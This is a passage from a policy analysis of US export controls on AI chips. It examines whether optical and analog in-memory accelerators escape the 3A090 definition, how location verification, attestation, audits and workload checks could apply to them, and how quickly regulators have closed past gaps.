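
The usual proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a landmark, a trusted server at a known location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond through optical fiber. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives an answer 4 milliseconds after sending its message, the signal traveled for at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 400 km away by fiber. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km away, and an answer from there would take at least 19 milliseconds over fiber.

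Radio and satellite links can be faster than fiber, so a verifier who wants a limit that holds whatever link a smuggler uses should assume 300 km per millisecond, which widens the circle to 600 km. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early, so a fast reply rules out distant places. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion can also cause the delay.

Real connections are slower than the physical limit, so landmarks first measure how long signals take to travel between them to learn the normal delay for a given distance. They then message the chip repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keep the fastest reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned briefing informed by interviews with seven professors, cites experiments that located devices to within 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. An earlier report with the same title,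 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a wider range of 10 to 1,000 km. GPS is far more precise, but equipment costing about $200 can fake its signal, and the signal may not reach inside a data center.

IAPS estimated that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes it among measures that the United States could implement in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years. Whatever the type of chip, the method can't track one that is switched off in a warehouse, and the owner has to let the messages through the data center's firewall.

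A photonic product's controller would also need to answer quickly, because the time it takes to prepare a reply counts as travel time. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the estimated distance.

### Keys, boot checks and licenses

Timing alone doesn't identify the device that replied. A smuggler could leave a cheap server in Malaysia to reply while the accelerators run in Shenzhen. To prevent this, the chip signs its reply with a secret key that exists only inside the chip, and the landmark checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer.

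Nvidia uses such keys in Fleet Intelligence, the software it now requires some overseas cloud providers to run. A program on the host computer asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and settings, and the GPU signs them. An Nvidia server then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence repeats this process, called remote attestation, daily or on demand, but only for Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

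Attestation is reliable only if the controller that produces the signature is secure. The controller has to store the signing key where ordinary software can't read it. It also needs secure boot, in which each program checks the signature of the next one before starting it, so that an owner can't load altered firmware that reports false measurements. Even then, someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*.

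License-based locking adds a penalty, because the controller lets the chip run only while it holds a valid, signed permission that the issuer can decline to renew. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a security processor that could include timed network checks in the boot process, so a maker could design a product that won't start if it is far from trusted servers. IAPS mentions a milder penalty, slowing the chip's links to other chips until the owner explains the problem.

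Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews two designs for stronger locks. One spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block counts down a usage allowance and disables essential logic when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. The other design, FlexHEG, puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors every instruction and data transfer to and from the AI chip. Ansari found no working prototype of such on-chip metering, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, plus 4 years before enough chips in use have it.

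### Where a mechanism could sit

An optical or analog product offers much the same places for a key or a lock as a GPU server does.

| Place | What a check there identifies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Digital control die | The die and anything permanently joined to it | The designer must include it before manufacture |
| Host board | The server or card | The owner can move the accelerator to another host |
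| Firmware | The software version | An owner can copy a key that the hardware doesn't protect |

The control die is the best place for these mechanisms. Ten thousand of the security blocks would contain up to 400 million transistors, less than 1 percent of the 50 billion in Lightmatter's package. On the older 28-nanometer process that a Chinese designer might use, they would cover about 30 square millimeters, but a small chip could use far fewer blocks. Analog in-memory chips usually have digital circuits on the same die as the memory array, so they could use the same security designs as a GPU.

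The host board can help with communication, as it already does for GPUs. Most GPUs can't run the location protocol themselves, so the host's processor runs it for them. *Location Verification for AI Chips* specifies that the host should pass on only messages the accelerator has signed, because a host with its own copy of the key could respond in place of an accelerator that had been moved elsewhere. An optical card without a protected key would not meet this requirement, even in a very secure server.

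Firmware is the cheapest option because companies can change it after they sell a chip. It is probably good enough for an owner who wants to show compliance, but too weak to stop a smuggler.

Lightmatter and Lightelligence's published accounts of their processors deal mainly with speed, precision and power. They don't settle whether the control chips have a protected key or secure boot, so a regulator would have to ask each company.

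### When a lock binds the core

An optical core multiplies whatever light and weight settings it receives and runs no program, so a lock has to stop the electronics that supply those inputs and read the results. In Lightmatter's processor, those electronics sit in dies stacked with the photonic cores. To replace them, a buyer would have to detach the dies and design new ones that kept about a million photonic components stable. It would be easier to attack the lock itself, as a smuggler would with a GPU.

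A core sold as a separate module is much less secure. Its inputs are voltages or light, and it responds the same way to any controller. A buyer could drive a 128 × 128 core with 128 input converters, 128 output converters and amplifiers, and circuits to set its 16,384 weights. Converters that run at 1 billion samples per second are ordinary parts, and they are too slow to fall under the older US entry on converter modules. Building such a controller would be a serious engineering project, but a state-backed laboratory could do it.

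The location check could also fail if the optical core is in a separate module, because the registered controller could stay in Malaysia and answer the landmarks while the core worked in China. Printer makers put chips in their cartridges so that printers will reject cartridges from the wrong region. A similar chip in an optical module would let the original controller reject other modules, but it couldn't stop another controller from using the original module. Free-space systems such as Lumai's are the most exposed to this separation.

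A designer could make the photonic core harder to separate from its electronics by putting the converters in the same module. The designer could also encrypt the calibration settings that each core needs and release them only to a licensed controller. However, a buyer could measure the core and work out new settings. The 2026 experiment in which a language model characterized and tuned an optical network from measurements suggests that working out new settings is getting easier.

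Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by a hardware fingerprint, small physical differences that no two chips share, instead of a stored key. Their method recognized individual GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. Optical cores might suit this approach because manufacturing gives each one its own pattern of errors, which a known set of inputs would reveal. But the pattern drifts with temperature, and an owner might adjust a core's weight settings to imitate another core.

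Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as international nuclear inspections do, instead of trying to prevent it completely. For a separate module, that could mean a seal between the core and its controller that breaks if anyone pulls them apart, though someone would have to inspect the seal.

### Counting operations and repeating a run

Some proposals would limit or record how much computing a chip does. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory traffic and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and owners can access them through firmware. An optical product's controller could estimate its computing by counting how often it sends inputs through the array and multiplying by the array's size.

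That total could be much larger than the useful work. A 128 × 128 array performs 16,384 MACs per cycle, but a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs uses only 10,000 of them. If the chip also computes each product four times to average out noise, the counter records about 6.6 times as many MACs as the layer needs. A regulator would have to decide which figure counts toward a limit and how to compare noisy 8-bit operations with a GPU's 16-bit operations.

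A guarantee processor avoids part of this problem because it can monitor data entering and leaving the chip, regardless of what hardware does the multiplication. The resulting slowdown is unknown even for GPUs, and it could be larger for optical chips because their small arrays move more data per operation.

To let a verifier check a declared workload, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording the inputs and outputs of the whole cluster and later testing the owner's claims against that record. The simplest test is to rerun part of the work and compare the results. On digital chips, the results can match bit for bit if the software fixes the order of additions, because changing that order can cause small rounding differences.

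Analog results won't match from run to run because the noise is different each time. If noise changed only 1 reading in 100, two runs of a product with 128 outputs would agree completely about 28 percent of the time, and ten products in a row would all agree about three times in a million. The real rate of changed readings is probably higher, because PACE's average accuracy of 7.61 bits corresponds to an error of about 0.5 percent, more than one step of an 8-bit converter, though some of that error may repeat between runs.

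A verifier could accept results that are close enough, but a cheater could then alter them within the allowed error. The problem would be worst for gradients. In Wu and colleagues' example of +10.0 and −9.9, a verifier who allowed a 1 percent error in each number would pass any sum from −0.1 to 0.3.

Saving the analog readings would solve much of this. The verifier could rerun the digital steps exactly from the saved readings and compare each analog product with its true value. A 128 × 128 array at 1 gigahertz produces 128 gigabytes of 8-bit readings per second, which is far too much to store. A controller could instead save readings at random moments, and the verifier could test whether their errors had the usual spread. Substituting a smaller model would produce errors outside that spread. This works only if the owner can't alter the controller.

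Records collected outside the chip don't depend on how it multiplies. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power use and network traffic have recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy in a cooperative setting. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against owners who disguise their work, and those trained on GPU data would need new examples from optical hardware.

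The Chip Security Act doesn't depend on any of these workload checks. The bill as introduced would have required Commerce to study them. Huizenga's June 2026 text no longer names them, but it lets Commerce examine other methods of preventing unauthorized use.

### Options that need no chip feature

The May 2025 text of the Act required every covered chip to be "outfitted with" mechanisms that check its location. The July 2025 draft changed this to "be secured by", which fits measures taken outside the chip. The June 2026 text accepts four kinds of mechanism, one of which is timed signals. Eastland reported in December that the final bill will require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that it will still allow a choice of mechanism.

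**On-site audits.** The June text accepts periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site. Avellar and Grunewald describe an inspector who checks the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against those reported to BIS, and they rate such visits as highly effective but expensive. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that equipment works. For an optical accelerator, this check should include running a known matrix product through the core, since a genuine controller could be attached to an empty module.

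Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move equipment beforehand. The word allows surprise visits but doesn't require them.

**Owner certification.** A company can instead certify periodically that all its covered chips are accounted for. It must show that it keeps continuous, secure control of them, including their operation, repair and disposal. The July 2025 draft limited this option to companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries. The June text adds any entity that Commerce considers reliable, which could include a European cloud provider. However, the conditions on control still mention only companies headquartered in the United States. The option suits an operator that runs optical accelerators in its own data centers, but a startup that sells them outright would depend on its customers to certify.

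Commerce could also approve any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. Avellar and Grunewald suggest short-notice requests to return randomly chosen chips, which would need no electronics in the chip. This would be practical for a plug-in card but much less so for a free-space system that must be carefully realigned after being moved.

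A covered optical chip with no built-in mechanism could therefore still be exported lawfully. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, presents this flexibility as a benefit for data centers cut off from the internet. Audits may also be easier for optical chips than for GPUs while volumes are small. An inspector could examine all of the few hundred servers a year that Peddie estimates for Q.ANT's line, but would have to sample Nvidia's chips.

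The government would probably leave most of that work to companies. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the committee version, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), assumes only ten additional BIS employees and $12 million in spending through 2031. Avellar and Grunewald would like BIS to accredit private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

Audits also depend on a list of what should be at each site. BIS holds license applications and export filings, which record shipments, not current inventories. The June text would let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and user, and require designers and sellers to supply the information. An optical chip outside the definition would have no license application and would not appear in that record, so an inspector could not use either to tell whether one was missing.

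## Could regulators extend the rules before these chips matter?

Regulators probably have enough time to extend the rules. Optical accelerators look at least three or four years away from volume production, and BIS has closed most recent gaps in its chip rules within a year and a half. It is less certain that officials would use that time. They have usually acted after many chips had passed through a gap, and since 2025 they have loosened some chip controls while tightening others.

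### How long a new accelerator takes

The history of digital accelerators other than GPUs is the best guide to whether regulators could extend the rules in time. The table compares three of these accelerators with the optical companies that have the clearest schedules.

| Accelerator | Work began | First systems in use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | 2013 | 2015 | 2017–2018 |
| Cerebras | 2016 | 2019 | 2024 |
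| Groq | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
| Lightelligence | 2017 | 2025 (PACE 2) | Not yet; PACE 3 samples due in 2027 |
| Lightmatter Envise | 2017 | None | Not yet; planned for 2030 or later |
| Q.ANT | 2018 | 2025 | Not yet; next systems due in late 2027 |
| Neurophos | 2020 | None | Not yet; first systems due in mid-2028 |

Google designed, built and installed its first TPU in 15 months. The chip only ran models that were already trained, and it had to support only Google's own software because Google was the only customer. A version that could also train models followed in 2017, and outside customers could rent it from 2018.

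Cerebras, which makes a chip the size of a dinner plate, and Groq, whose founder had worked on the TPU, needed outside buyers. Each had a working product within about four years, then took another four or five to find large customers. Cerebras's sales passed $100 million in the first half of 2024, mostly to a single company in Abu Dhabi.

If optical companies follow the same path, those with systems in use since 2025 would reach volume around 2029 or 2030, which is consistent with Lightmatter's roadmap. Neurophos would get there around 2032 if it delivers its first system on schedule. Optical companies may well be slower, because Cerebras and Groq could order from ordinary chip factories, while a photonic company also has to work out new packaging and calibration. But a cloud company short of chips might speed them up by paying in advance, as Google in effect did, and language models that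 write code could reduce the work of adapting software.

Analog chips with capacitor cells could arrive sooner than optical chips, since ordinary digital chip factories can make them. EnCharge's laptop chip already scores just above the lowest TPP threshold. A data-center version might take two or three years, so regulators should watch analog companies at least as closely as optical ones.

### The record of closing gaps

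The next table measures how long past gaps stayed open after the first public report or official acknowledgment.

| Gap | Known from | Closed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips trimmed to fit the October 2022 rule | November 2022 | November 2023 | 12 months |
| Nvidia's H20, a chip for inference | November 2023 | April 2025, reopened that summer | 17 months |
| High-bandwidth memory sold to China | Mid-2024 | December 2024 | Nearly 6 months |
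| Foundry orders from hidden Chinese customers | October 2024 | January 2025 | 3 months |
| Sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries | May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 months |
| Chips rented through overseas data centers | October 2023 | November 2026 | 37 months |

The 2022 rule applied only to chips with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. The changes took little design work, and the new chips reached buyers within months. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s that Nvidia had sold legally.

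Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 thresholds. It is slow at training but about 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference because of its memory, which TPP doesn't measure. Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million of them, worth over $16 billion, when the US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a license to export them. Officials could make the same mistake with analog in-memory chips, whose main advantage also lies in how they handle memory.

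The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the foundry gap fastest. In October 2024 a research firm found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei accelerator. BIS sent letters to chipmakers within weeks and published its foundry rule in January 2025. But according to the Institute for Progress, Huawei had already obtained over two million advanced dies through shell companies. Plans for the memory controls leaked nearly six months early, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply of memory.

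Sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries have required a license since November 2023, and that requirement never lapsed, as the National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains. But BIS's decision not to enforce the "global diffusion" rule led some exporters to conclude that a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia could now buy the chips without one. Lawyers quoted by Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, likewise regarded the guidance of May 31, 2026 as more a clarification than a new curb.

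Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) reports that BIS acted quickly once the gap became embarrassing. It posted guidance on a Sunday, after an unsigned paper about the gap, dated two days earlier, circulated in Washington. One industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through before then. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because an earlier letter already barred such sales. The estimate and Nvidia's statement can both be true only if server makers or resellers without such a letter did much of the shipping. The guidance didn't require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

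The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took longest to restrict remote access. Commenters on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy, and in October 2023 BIS said it shared the concern. Since 2009, however, it had advised that selling computing as a service fell outside export controls. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of the rule, because BIS had itself pressed Congress for a law granting that authority, which has not passed. An amendment to cover optical chips would not raise this doubt, because Congress clearly gave BIS the power to list goods.

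The date when BIS closes a gap in its rules matters less than the number of chips sold before then, since BIS rarely recalls them. Suppose BIS took a year to act, and in that year one company shipped 100,000 optical processors as fast as Lightmatter's. Q.ANT's chief executive says his company could take an order of that size. At a TPP of 2,100 each, the processors would total 210 million, equal to about 5,800 of Nvidia's B200s. The 1.3 million H20s on order in 2025 had a combined TPP of roughly 3 billion. A year's delay in restricting optical chips would therefore involve about 7 percent as much TPP as the delay in restricting the H20, even if optical TPP is worth as much as digital TPP.

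### Five tools, fastest first

The quickest tool is an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. The letter takes effect on receipt, and BIS doesn't have to publish it. BIS used such letters to stop Nvidia's A100 sales to China in August 2022, six weeks before the first chip rule, and again for the H20. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a rival with a similar chip can keep selling.

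BIS also has to tie the letter to a use it already restricts. For the H20, it cited the risk that buyers would build supercomputers. The regulations define a supercomputer by its speed in 64-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, and the 32-bit threshold is 200 quadrillion operations per second. An optical array with 8-bit converters performs no 32-bit operations, so a facility that uses only these arrays might never qualify. BIS would do better to cite the risk of military use, as it did in 2022, because that reason can cover any item under US jurisdiction.

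An amendment to 3A090 would most likely be an interim final rule, which takes months to draft but can take effect the day BIS publishes it. Comments can come afterwards because Congress exempted export controls from the usual duty to consult first. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) describes two such rules that took effect immediately in December 2024, although companies had until the end of the month to comply with some parts. The rule on remote access took effect four days after its public release, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS will take comments until January 19, 2027. BIS has defended this speed by arguing that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts.

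End-use controls restrict what a buyer does with a product. A control that BIS has already written can apply immediately to a new kind of chip, but only if it covers that chip and the exporter knows about the use. The Institute for Progress argued that Tencent and DeepSeek had probably already broken the supercomputer rule with chips they bought legally, which suggests that exporters either did not know how the chips would be used or did not ask.

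The remote-access rule is the newest control of this kind. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives its threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 330 B200s, made available to Chinese-headquartered companies at one data center or several linked ones. Only chips that BIS already covers count toward the total, so a data center could stay under the limit with 300 B200s and any number of uncovered optical processors. The rule would still apply to a developer that trained a frontier model partly on optical chips, because the 8,600 B200s needed for the gradients in the earlier estimate are about 26 times the threshold, but it would not apply to a company that only ran models on optical chips. BIS could fix this by counting every accelerator in the building once any covered chip is present.

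Once BIS adds a company to the Entity List, suppliers need a license to send it goods under US jurisdiction, whatever the technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the listing of 13 Chinese entities that were developing advanced chips, with a designation that also requires foreign foundries to get a license before supplying them. One of the 13 was Biren, which later worked with Lightelligence on an optical switching system. BIS can list many companies at once, as it did with 140 in December 2024. But other agencies have to agree to a listing, and a company can set up a new subsidiary faster than officials can find it.

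The slowest route is the formal procedure for "emerging and foundational technologies" under section 1758 of the 2018 export control law. BIS must give notice, take comments, and consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology and how a control would affect American research. In November 2018 it asked the public about 14 broad categories, which included AI chipsets and "memory-centric logic", a close relative of in-memory computing. Eight years later it is not known to have listed an optical or in-memory processor through this procedure. The procedure would give companies advance warning of a control, which helps a young industry, but BIS has little reason to use it when an interim rule would achieve the same result.

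### Rewriting the definition

BIS has covered analog chips by name before. The October 2022 version of 3A090 had a paragraph on "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computational units. A chip was covered if it could exchange 600 gigabytes per second with other chips and its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by 8 whatever its real precision, reached 4,800. In 2023, BIS replaced that paragraph and three others with the current text, which mentions only digital units. Commenters had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation".

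BIS removed its wording on analog chips, which helps a seller who argues that an optical core doesn't count. BIS can answer that it kept in-memory processors among its examples and never said it intended to release anything. The uncertainty has lasted three years, about as long as the uncertainty over remote access.

The simplest fix is to delete "digital", so that the entry covers chips with "one or more processing units". That would settle whether the optical part of a hybrid chip counts. The bit length of an analog signal would still be undefined, so BIS would also need to add a note that sets it at the resolution of the converters. It would still be unclear whether the entry covers a photonic die shipped without its electronics, because it is hard to say whether a passive piece of glass and silicon is a processing unit.

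BIS could go further and count every physical MAC, whatever performs it. This would also cover devices that nobody wants to control, such as optical switches. An optical switch sends each incoming beam to a chosen output, which is mathematically a multiplication by a matrix of ones and zeros, and some switches use the same interferometer meshes as optical processors. The table compares three devices' scores under such a rule and under the 2022 formula.

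| Device | Every physical MAC counts | October 2022 formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter processor | 1,050 to 2,100 | 520 to 1,050 | Runs small neural networks |
| Capacitor array, 1,000 trillion one-bit cell operations per second | 2,000 | 16,000 | Scores 250 on full 8-bit products |
| 64 × 64 optical switch, 100 billion two-bit symbols per second per port | About 1,640 | About 6,550 | Moves data |

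The switch would exceed the threshold under either rule, which is 1,600 in the first case and 4,800 in the second. BIS said in 2023 that it never meant 3A090 to cover telecommunications equipment, so an exemption for devices whose main function is to carry or route data would fit its policy. The exemption would need careful wording, because a programmable mesh sold as a switch can also multiply matrices.

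A count of MACs would also underrate crossbars that solve equations and Q.ANT's nonlinear optical elements, though neither is a concern at present sizes.

Effective bits would describe an analog chip more fairly than converter resolution, but a seller could manipulate them. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion MACs per second at 4 effective bits would have a TPP of 8,000. Averaging 16 runs of each calculation would add two bits but cut the speed to one-sixteenth, lowering the score to 750. The existing instruction to use the highest score would keep the chip's score at 8,000, but the seller could still ship it with a dimmer laser. In a chip where amplifier noise dominates, a laser a quarter as bright reduces precision by two bits, which halves the score to 4,000, below the 4,800 threshold. The buyer could then install a brighter laser.

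A rule based on measured throughput would avoid most of these problems. BIS could ask how many tokens per second a chip produces when it runs a standard open model at close to normal accuracy. An optical switch would score zero, and a chip slowed by reloading weights would score low.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, is a partial precedent. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chip's TPP, its memory bandwidth and capacity, and the speed of its links to other chips. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale, and BIS can revoke its approval at any time.

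Those laboratories check whether a chip stays at or below published figures for a design that is already on sale. A throughput test for classification would be harder to run. The result would depend on the chip's software, which improves after the sale, and a company that wanted a low score could submit its chip with poor software. It would also depend on the model used, since a flash-based chip might run a small model very well and a large one not at all. A foundry also needs to know a chip's classification before making the first one, when there is no chip to test.

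The January 2026 rule also limits memory bandwidth. A license application for China gets case-by-case review only if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and exchanges less than 6,500 gigabytes per second with its main memory. In 2025, the Institute for Progress had proposed memory bandwidth as a general control parameter to deal with the H20. It also suggested an alternative, which was to cover any data-center chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory that BIS already controls as a separate part. Either measure would work well for optical processors, most of which must fetch their weights from memory, but would miss an analog chip that keeps an entire model in its own cells, because the rule covers only traffic to separate memory chips.

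Counting traffic inside the array would go too far, because it would restrict even chips of very modest speed. A single 128 × 128 array uses 16,384 weights a billion times a second, which at 8 bits is about 16,000 gigabytes per second, well above the limit. For analog in-memory chips, the number of weights a chip can store is probably a better second measure than any kind of bandwidth. A threshold of several billion weights would exempt camera chips but cover a chip that could hold a useful language model.

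The tariff that the United States imposed on some AI chips in January 2026 shows another way to write the definition. It uses the TPP formula but applies to a "logic integrated circuit", or an article that contains one, and never mentions digital processing units. A package with an electronic control die clearly contains a logic circuit, but a seller could still argue that the logic circuit itself must reach the required TPP, so the new wording wouldn't settle the dispute. The tariff's TPP ranges are also very narrow. One runs from 14,000 to 17,500, which covers the H200, and the other from 20,800 to 21,100, which covers AMD's MI325X. Ranges fitted this closely to two known products are no use for regulating chips that don't exist yet.

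A combination of changes might be adequate, although no single change is. BIS could delete the word "digital", set the bit length to the converter's resolution, exempt equipment that only moves data, and let a maker whose chip has low measured throughput apply for a lower classification. The burden of proof would then fall on the maker, as it does under the foundry presumption, and BIS would have to define a throughput test only for makers that applied.

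### Europe and the multilateral list

The United States can use its foreign direct product rule to regulate some European chips without Europe's help. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept the provision's worldwide scope. An amended definition would therefore cover some European photonic chips as soon as it took effect. European governments tend to resent this use of American law, and the provision does not reach chips that a company designs and makes without the relevant American tools.

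The multilateral route is nearly blocked because the Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus and Russia is a member. BIS said in 2023 that it would submit the 3A090 items to the group for adoption. Three years later, AI chips defined by TPP are not known to be on the agreed list. A control on optical chips would have poorer prospects, because they are harder to define and there is less evidence that they are dangerous.

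European countries have worked around this. In March 2023 the Dutch government announced its own controls on lithography machines, which took effect that September. In 2024 Britain and Germany each added national controls on quantum computers and some chip technologies. The European Commission then put many such items into the common EU list in 2025. The Parliament and the member states had about two months to object, and the new list took effect that November.

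A German control on Q.ANT's exports could therefore take about six months from a decision to act. EU law lets other member states block a particular export on the basis of another country's national control list, but doesn't require them to. A company could for a time ship from a neighboring country that had not imposed a similar control.

That decision would probably take much longer. Photonics is one of the few areas of computing hardware where Europe thinks it has a lead, and public grants pay for much of it. A European government would be restricting its own promising companies to support an American chip policy that Europe has never fully adopted.

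### Will, staff and startups

Politics is the most serious obstacle in Washington as well. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite estimates that this would let Chinese buyers buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. They argue that the United States has never decided whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or shape the conditions under which it develops.

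BIS would find it hard to justify a new control on optical chips without explaining why they should face stricter rules than the much stronger H200. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than seven times the higher of Lightmatter's two scores. The January rule also favors established products, since it covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it. If BIS brought a later optical chip into 3A090.a, applications to sell it to China would face a presumption of denial, while applications for the H200 would not.

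In the autumn, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed course and issued its toughest rule in years. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of a split within the government. It also suggests that a technical fix to 3A090 might wait until someone in the White House wants it.

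BIS will have little spare capacity in early 2027. Data centers that already supply significant computing to Chinese-headquartered companies have until mid-February, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. BIS must also handle new license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and read the comments on the rule. Revising the definitions also requires specialists. In 2023 BIS worked out the TPP formula with an industry advisory committee, which took about a year. Few people understand both optical computing and export law, and most of those who do probably work for the companies concerned. The open comment period still gives outsiders an easy chance to raise the word "digital" with BIS before any product depends on it.

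Young companies would bear most of the burden of a broad definition. Once a chip is in 3A090, its maker needs a license to sell it in Singapore or Brazil unless the buyer is American-owned, in which case it must still send BIS monthly reports. Nvidia can spread that work over millions of chips, but a startup with a few hundred can't.

The foundry presumption is aimed at China but can also affect companies in other countries. The November rule gave factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption when they make chips for designers that BIS has not approved or authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers headquartered in Israel, among other countries, cannot become authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The presumption could apply to the companion chips of Israeli optical computing startups such as LightSolver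 and CogniFiber, though not to their photonic dies.

BIS could soften the effect with an allowance for small quantities. The "global diffusion" rule had one that let a company export a combined TPP of more than 24 million without a license, but the November rule abolished it. For processors with a TPP of 2,100, such an allowance would cover more than 11,000 units, far more than any optical company now makes. An optical startup could then sell to customers outside China with little paperwork, and BIS would have a definition in force before the industry produced chips in large numbers.
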